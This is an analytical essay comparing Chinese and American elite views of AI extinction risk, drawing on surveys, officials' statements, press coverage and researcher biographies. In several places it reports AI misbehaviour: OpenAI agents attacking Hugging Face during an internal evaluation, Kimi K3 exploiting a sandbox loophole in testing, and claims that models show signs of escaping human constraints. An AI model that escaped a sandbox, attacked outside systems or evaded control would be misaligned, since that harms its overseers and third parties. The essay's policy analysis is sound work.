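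Many Chinese readers drew the opposite conclusion. Irene Zhang reports that commenters on Liu's post dismissed Amodei's warnings as tired alarmism, and that political analysts in Beijing use balance sheets and polls to explain what American executives do. At a machine-learning conference in Seoul that summer, she told a Chinese attendee that Amodei wants democracies to lead in AI because he sincerely believes in democracy and in AI's power. The man had worked around AI for years, and he found this explanation almost too simple to be plausible.

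The two elites seem to hold different beliefs about each other as well as about AI. A Chinese founder who assumes American warnings serve a commercial or anti-Chinese purpose will learn little about AI from hearing more of them. Coxon's resignation frightened many Americans, but much of the Chinese audience was suspicious of it.

### What surveys have measured

The best-known survey evidence of a gap between the countries dates from 2016 and concerns timing. Katja Grace and colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. One question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave an even chance of this happening within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America. The figure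 was 28 years for China and 76 for the United States.

Chinese-educated researchers thus expected machines to match and outdo people around 2044, close to Huang's forecast, while American-educated ones expected it around 2092. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese researchers have always been skeptical of advanced AI. But the figures don't measure whether the two groups disagreed about the danger. They also predate large language models, and some of the Chinese-educated respondents were probably working in America.

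The median estimates of 5% and 10% mentioned earlier come from a later survey by Grace and colleagues, who questioned 2,778 researchers in 2023. The 5% figure is the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The 10% figure is the probability that this happens because people can't control advanced AI. The second scenario is part of the first, so it can't be more likely, but different people answered the two questions, and the more specific wording probably made the danger easier to imagine.

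A translator's choice of words could therefore account for a difference of a few percentage points between countries. Smith, who cites the survey, gives no separate figures for Chinese researchers. Hubinger's estimate of over 10% is above the median but not extreme for this group.

The best survey from inside China covers students. For *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, Nick Corvino and Boshen Li surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University in April 2024. Many of China's AI founders trained at these two schools. About 80% of the students agreed that AI would do more good than harm for society, and only 7.5% disagreed. They ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics.

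These students still cared about the risks of AI. About 85% wanted the government to regulate it, and 61% thought it would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated. Among their concerns about AI in particular, existential risk came third, after surveillance and misinformation. The two rankings are compatible, because someone can think AI is less likely than nuclear war to end humanity but still consider extinction one of the worst things AI could do.

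Surveillance, the students' top answer, was also the most politically awkward one on the list, so they apparently felt free enough to give it. That makes it harder to argue that they hid a fear of extinction, which is a less sensitive subject. On this evidence, young people at China's best universities were aware of the danger of extinction in 2024 but usually thought other dangers were greater.

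Most of the students will never run an AI company, and those who join one may change their minds after seeing what its models can do. There seems to be no anonymous survey of Chinese AI researchers from 2025 or 2026 that would show whether this has happened. There are no surveys of executives in either country, so any estimate of how many privately fear losing control of AI is a guess.

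## Could circumstances explain the difference better than ideas?

Circumstances explain China's rejection of an American-led slowdown better than lineage does, and they probably explain much of the recent rise in official Chinese worry about AI. They explain less well why Americans warned about superintelligence in 2015, before anyone had built a frightening model, or why Chinese founders stayed quiet after their own models had surpassed the ones that alarmed Americans in 2023.

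Each of the main rival explanations makes a prediction that lineage does not.

| Explanation | Claim | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the frontier | Chinese developers have not yet met the dangerous behavior | They will start to warn as their models improve, whatever they have read |
| Material position | Few chips and strong robotics make a sudden explosion of intelligence seem unlikely | Expectations will change when the supply of chips changes |
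| Trust in state control | The government could shut a dangerous system down | People who doubt the government's technical reach will worry more |
| Suspicion of American motives | The warnings serve American interests | Chinese audiences will listen to the same warning from someone else |

### Distance from the frontier

Five days after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, reporters in Shanghai asked Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, for his view. According to Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet to see frontier risks* (2026), Xu said that American companies had so much computing power that perhaps only they knew how advanced their models were, and that they might perceive a type of risk that Chinese developers could not. Chinese developers might therefore need to "speed up their pace" until they could feel the risks too. Huawei later published the exchange, and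 IT之家's *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发* (2026) reports that he thought Chinese developers might then come to feel the same way as the Americans.

Zilan Qian told The Wall Street Journal that people at American labs "may see more dangerous things" (Stan, *‘Speed up their pace’*, 2026). Commentators cited in 快科技's *美国巨头们呼吁放缓AI开发* (2026) also attribute the disagreement to the two industries being at different stages of development.

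Xu has a commercial interest in this argument, because Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of the equipment for training advanced models. But he conceded that the American fears might be justified, which the foreign ministry had not done.

Chinese developers have begun to meet some of the same problems. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, mentions a recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by Liang Wenfeng, that warns that the behavior of AI agents can be "untrustworthy". She also reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in a sandbox, a closed test environment, during cybersecurity testing. Business Report's *The US and China diverge on how best to manage AI’s growing risks* finds that Chinese safety research is moving from what models say to what they can do as the companies approach the frontier. This is what the distance explanation predicts, though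 saying that agents can be untrustworthy is a much weaker claim than saying that AI could end humanity.

In May 2023, Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The most capable public model at the time was GPT-4, and DeepSeek released a stronger one, R1, in January 2025. If developers became frightened once their models reached a certain capability, Chinese founders should have been giving similar warnings by then, but they were not. The closest they came was a pledge on AI safety that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed in December 2024, which proposed a system for testing models.

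Martin Chorzempa's description of Chinese labs as fast followers suggests why. The first company to build a model of a given strength doesn't know what the model will do. The second company knows that the first one survived, and may be able to copy its safety methods. If so, Chinese founders would become afraid only after taking the lead, not when they catch up, as Xu expects. But Evan Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, so there may be no safety methods to copy when they matter most.

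### Chips and robots

Qian argues that each country's researchers imagine a route to AGI that suits what they already have. Scarce chips could honestly lead someone to expect slow progress, as a standard formula for bottlenecks shows:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of time waiting for chips + share of time on other work ÷ speed-up of other work)

Researchers who are short of chips have a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion, whether or not Bostrom or Confucius influenced them. If AI made everything in a laboratory ten times as fast except waiting for chips to run experiments, a laboratory that used to spend 30% of its time waiting would become 2.7 times as fast overall. One that used to spend 70% of its time waiting would become only 1.4 times as fast. These figures are hypothetical, but Xu said that Huawei could not make enough AI equipment to meet demand in China.

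Some independent evidence supports the other half of Qian's argument, about robotics. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes a policy text that mentions embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical body, in the same sentence as the search for paths to AGI. A report on Wuhan by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes developers who expect AGI to emerge from systems that learn from all human activity in the city and improve as people use them. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, Brian Tse of Concordia AI has observed that the Chinese AI community thinks more about practical applications than about timelines and intelligence explosions.

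The explanation doesn't fit everyone. Liang's remarks to investors were closer to the American view, and Qian herself thinks China is further along in self-improvement than many Westerners realize, partly because Chinese researchers describe it in different terms. So some of the apparent difference in expectations may be a difference in vocabulary.

Slow progress gives people more time to notice mistakes, but an AI that had spread gradually through factories, hospitals and delivery robots would be harder to switch off than one in a single data center.

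### Who could switch it off?

The idea that Beijing could simply shut down a rogue AI has some basis in how the government treats technology companies. Chinese carmakers had expected approval for certain autonomous driving systems in 2025 and had begun preparing for mass production. After three university students died in a crash that March while using Xiaomi's assisted-driving mode, regulators slowed the approvals, according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026). An executive who saw this may assume that the government would step in before AI got out of control, and that warning the public is not a company's job.

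The government also decides which models may launch. Developers must register each one with the Cyberspace Administration of China and show that it meets official standards. According to China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, a standard that took effect in November 2025 requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly. The standard covers 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values."

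These controls were poorly suited to the incidents of 2026. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal evaluation, so a check before public release would have come too late. A bank of questions tests a model's answers to users and would miss the danger here, which lay in what the agents did when no user was talking to them. An internet blackout would stop a rogue system inside China, but it could do little about copies on foreign computers.

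People close to the government seem worried about losing control of AI. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises China's cabinet, told Pekingnology that this was the most concerning risk from AI and had already begun to emerge. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, quotes an official Chinese call to make sure that people can "press the stop button at critical moments". The call suggests some doubt that they will be able to.

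No leading Chinese founder seems to have cited trust in the state as a reason for being calm about AGI. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mostly from journalists' accounts of the central government's thinking.

### Suspicion of American motives

Chinese readers have reasons to suspect that American companies use talk about AI for their own ends. The day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how he and other executives had promoted this story for years, to their own benefit. Wang later co-wrote "Superintelligence Strategy", one of the four essays that Chinese media summarized. Chinese readers could reasonably wonder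 whether it had the same purpose as the advertisement.

Warnings also make American models sound powerful. Zhu Songchun, the Beijing AGI researcher, has complained that Chinese bloggers exaggerate America's technological lead and encourage "blind worship" of the United States, according to a CSET translation.

If suspicion of American interests were the main obstacle, the same warning should be better received when it comes from another source. The Chinese press offers some support for this. In January 2026 People's Daily interviewed Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences about superintelligence (人民日报, 2026). Zeng said that today's method of training models on human feedback will probably not work on a superintelligence, and that he would rather go a little slower and build firm foundations for safety than lead humanity into a danger it could never escape. China Daily's *Superintelligence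 development* (2026) published excerpts in English under the heading "Better slow than sorry". Nobody in Beijing seems to have called his advice fearmongering, though it is close to what Amodei proposed eight months later.

Then in October, a month after the foreign ministry's rebuke, the Chinese outlet 澎湃新闻 interviewed Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of the group AI Safety Connect. The headline of *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026) is his question about what people should do if AI has a 20% chance of destroying humanity. He said that industries such as aviation and nuclear power accept risks far below 1%, sometimes as low as 0.001%. The 20% figure, which he attributed to pioneers including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, is 20,000 times the lowest of those risks.

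But the Chinese press did not reject every American warning. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) includes a translation of a Global Times report, carried by Guangming Online on September 10, about the Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity. The official objections began when Amodei combined the warning with a plan for pacing research and limiting China's access to chips. Suspicion of America therefore explains well why China rejected the plan. It explains less well why Chinese founders had said so little for years, because a founder who distrusted America could have warned about American AI.

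### From an ethics code to *Qiushi*

Looking at the order of events is one way to test whether circumstances or ideas better explain the difference. If capability gains and accidents drive worry about AI, Chinese statements should become more alarmed after these events, even if the three networks don't grow.

| Date | Chinese statement | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Experts advising the science ministry ask that AI always stay under human control | ChatGPT was still a year away |
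| September 2025 | A standards body revises its AI safety framework after one year | Reasoning models and capable small open models had spread |
| January 2026 | People's Daily interviews Zeng on superintelligence | Scientists abroad had called for a ban on developing it |
| September 2026 | A third version of the framework warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI | OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July |
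| November 2026 | *Qiushi* warns that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival | More incidents had come to light, and Xi was about to meet Trump |

The revisions of the framework are the best evidence for circumstances as the explanation. According to China Daily, the preface to the 2025 version cites breakthroughs "beyond expectation" as a reason for the changes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the new version covered chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. Officials were responding to what AI could do, and did not need a rationalist community to point it out.

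The *Qiushi* essay of November 16 fits the same pattern. It warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. That claim would have been much harder to support a year earlier. Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Two months before the essay, Jensen Huang had told an American audience that nobody in China talked about AI catastrophe.

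The essay has limits as evidence. jacquesthibs points out that some readers may see it as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy, and that it doesn't ask anyone to slow down. The Chinese phrase 智能爆发 can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. The essay appeared three days before Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen, and Beijing may have wanted to show that it took the subject seriously. Trump said after the meeting that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI.

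The incidents did not supply the essay's argument either. An attack on a website shows that AI agents can break rules. Concluding that AI could cause human extinction requires a theory in which AI improves itself rapidly and develops its own goals, and that theory came from I. J. Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom. By 2026 it was publicly available in Chinese. In August the columnist 余华莘 (2026) had explained intelligence explosions, longtermism and the definition of existential risk from Bostrom's institute to readers of the popular site Sina Finance.

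Scientists had also been raising these ideas with officials for years. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) trace China's official interest in catastrophic risk to a small group of worried scientists in the late 2010s. The group gained standing from international events, including the 2023 statement on extinction and that year's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. In February 2025 its members launched a Chinese counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The 2021 ethics code, which the Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes as the first hint of such concerns in Chinese policy, also came too early to be a response to ChatGPT.

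So the capability gains and incidents probably made the danger seem urgent to people in power, which the networks had not managed to do. But the networks' ideas, which had reached China through scientists and the press, contributed to that change. The people who changed their tone were officials and Party writers. Chinese founders read about the same incidents, and most still do not warn about losing control.

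### The climate parallel

China's leaders have previously come to take seriously a danger that at first seemed foreign. Chan (2026) argues in *How China became climate-pilled* that they once treated climate change as mostly someone else's problem. In the 1980s and 1990s, demand for electricity often exceeded supply by 10% to 20% at peak times, and officials feared any promise that would slow growth. China was a founding member of the United Nations' climate panel in 1988, but it resisted binding targets. Some Chinese commentators described a "low-carbon conspiracy" by the West to hold the country back.

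Then twelve government agencies spent four years studying how climate change would affect China itself. Their 2006 report found that it already threatened the country's ecosystems and food supply. Chan considers this a major turning point. Talk of a conspiracy stopped after 2011, when clean technology became a core part of the five-year plan, though he notes that censorship may have helped. He concludes that Chinese leaders could take large AI risks seriously without believing superintelligence is near, if they came to see those risks as a danger to China.

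The dates in his account suggest that change may not come quickly. In 2007, a year after the report, President Hu Jintao still said that rich countries should cut emissions first and that development was the priority for poorer ones. Chinese leaders could believe in the danger and still refuse to bear the economic cost of reducing it. Gao Wen took much the same position on AI in December.

The parallel between climate and AI has two weaknesses. First, a Chinese study of AI risk would have to rely more on theory, because the agencies could measure droughts and harvests but nobody can measure an extinction that hasn't happened. Second, many Chinese scientists belonged to the international field of climate science and shared its ideas, so both ideas and circumstances contributed to China's turn on climate.

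### Researchers who move

Yao Shunyu's earlier writings let readers compare what he said before and after he left OpenAI for Tencent. In 2022, as a doctoral student, he was the lead author of a paper on ReAct, a method that lets language models take actions as well as write. The paper included a short note that a model connected to the outside world might take harmful actions. In April 2025, while at OpenAI, he published *The Second Half*, an essay about choosing more useful problems for AI to solve rather than about danger.

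After Yao moved to Tencent, he talked mostly about competition. In January 2026 he was optimistic that Chinese teams could quickly catch up once someone had shown that a technique worked, according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. He doesn't seem to have warned about losing control of AI in either country, so the move to Tencent doesn't seem to have silenced him, and working at OpenAI evidently didn't lead him to give such warnings.

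A physicist with almost the same name, 姚顺宇, studied at Tsinghua before working at Anthropic. He left for Google DeepMind in 2025 and wrote that Anthropic's "anti-China statements" were about 40% of his reason. This is good evidence that politics can drive a Chinese-trained researcher away from the company most associated with AI risk, but it isn't evidence of what he thinks about the risk.

Two older returnees, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, do warn about AI's risks. Yao, a Turing Award winner, left Princeton for Tsinghua in 2004, five years before LessWrong existed. Zhang worked for Microsoft and was president of Baidu before he founded an AI institute at Tsinghua. In 2023 they started a series of international dialogues on AI safety with Bengio and Stuart Russell. At the fifth, in London in April 2026, participants warned that groups with limited skills could acquire some of a state's cyberattack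 abilities within a year, according to 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026). Both men were professors when the dialogues began, so they could speak more freely than a chief executive. They also had frequent contact with worried colleagues abroad, which fits the lineage explanation.

Some people who return to China keep reading what people in these networks read. Afra Wang's *Topology of "China AI"* profiles an engineer called H, who studied in California and now leads an open-source project at one of China's largest technology companies. He debates on LessWrong in the morning before driving to work. This shows that he has encountered rationalist ideas, but not that he accepts them, since many people go to LessWrong to disagree.

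These few cases were chosen because they are famous or because a journalist happened to meet them. A better test, which nobody seems to have run, would use the roughly 1,200 people who signed the July letter on slowing automated AI development. If lineage or workplace matters more than upbringing, Chinese-trained employees of American labs should have signed about as often as their colleagues in similar jobs. Visa worries might keep some of them from signing anything political, which could skew the comparison.

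### One event, two readings

The effect of circumstances may also depend on lineage. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of executives warn when they have had no contact with the networks and no news of a serious incident. News of an incident alone raises this to 6%, and contact alone raises it to 20%. If the two effects added up, 24% of executives with both would warn. But if contact leads people to see an incident as the start of something worse, the figure might be 60%. The extra 36 points come from the combination, so it would be a mistake to credit them all to the incident because it came last.

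The attack on Hugging Face may have worked this way. Amodei had worked on AI risk for a decade, and he saw the attack as a preview of something much worse. Chinese regulators were also worried about agents that evade controls or attack outside systems. They are drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which is a sensible response to a faulty product. Whether the standard is enough depends on whether the next failure will be of the same kind, which we can't learn from the attack alone.

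Circumstances also influence which ideas people find convincing. A company that is behind and short of chips has good reason to like a theory in which AGI arrives slowly and the leader makes the dangerous mistakes first. If Chinese labs took the lead, that theory would appeal to them less, and founders who already know Hinton's and Bostrom's arguments might read them differently.
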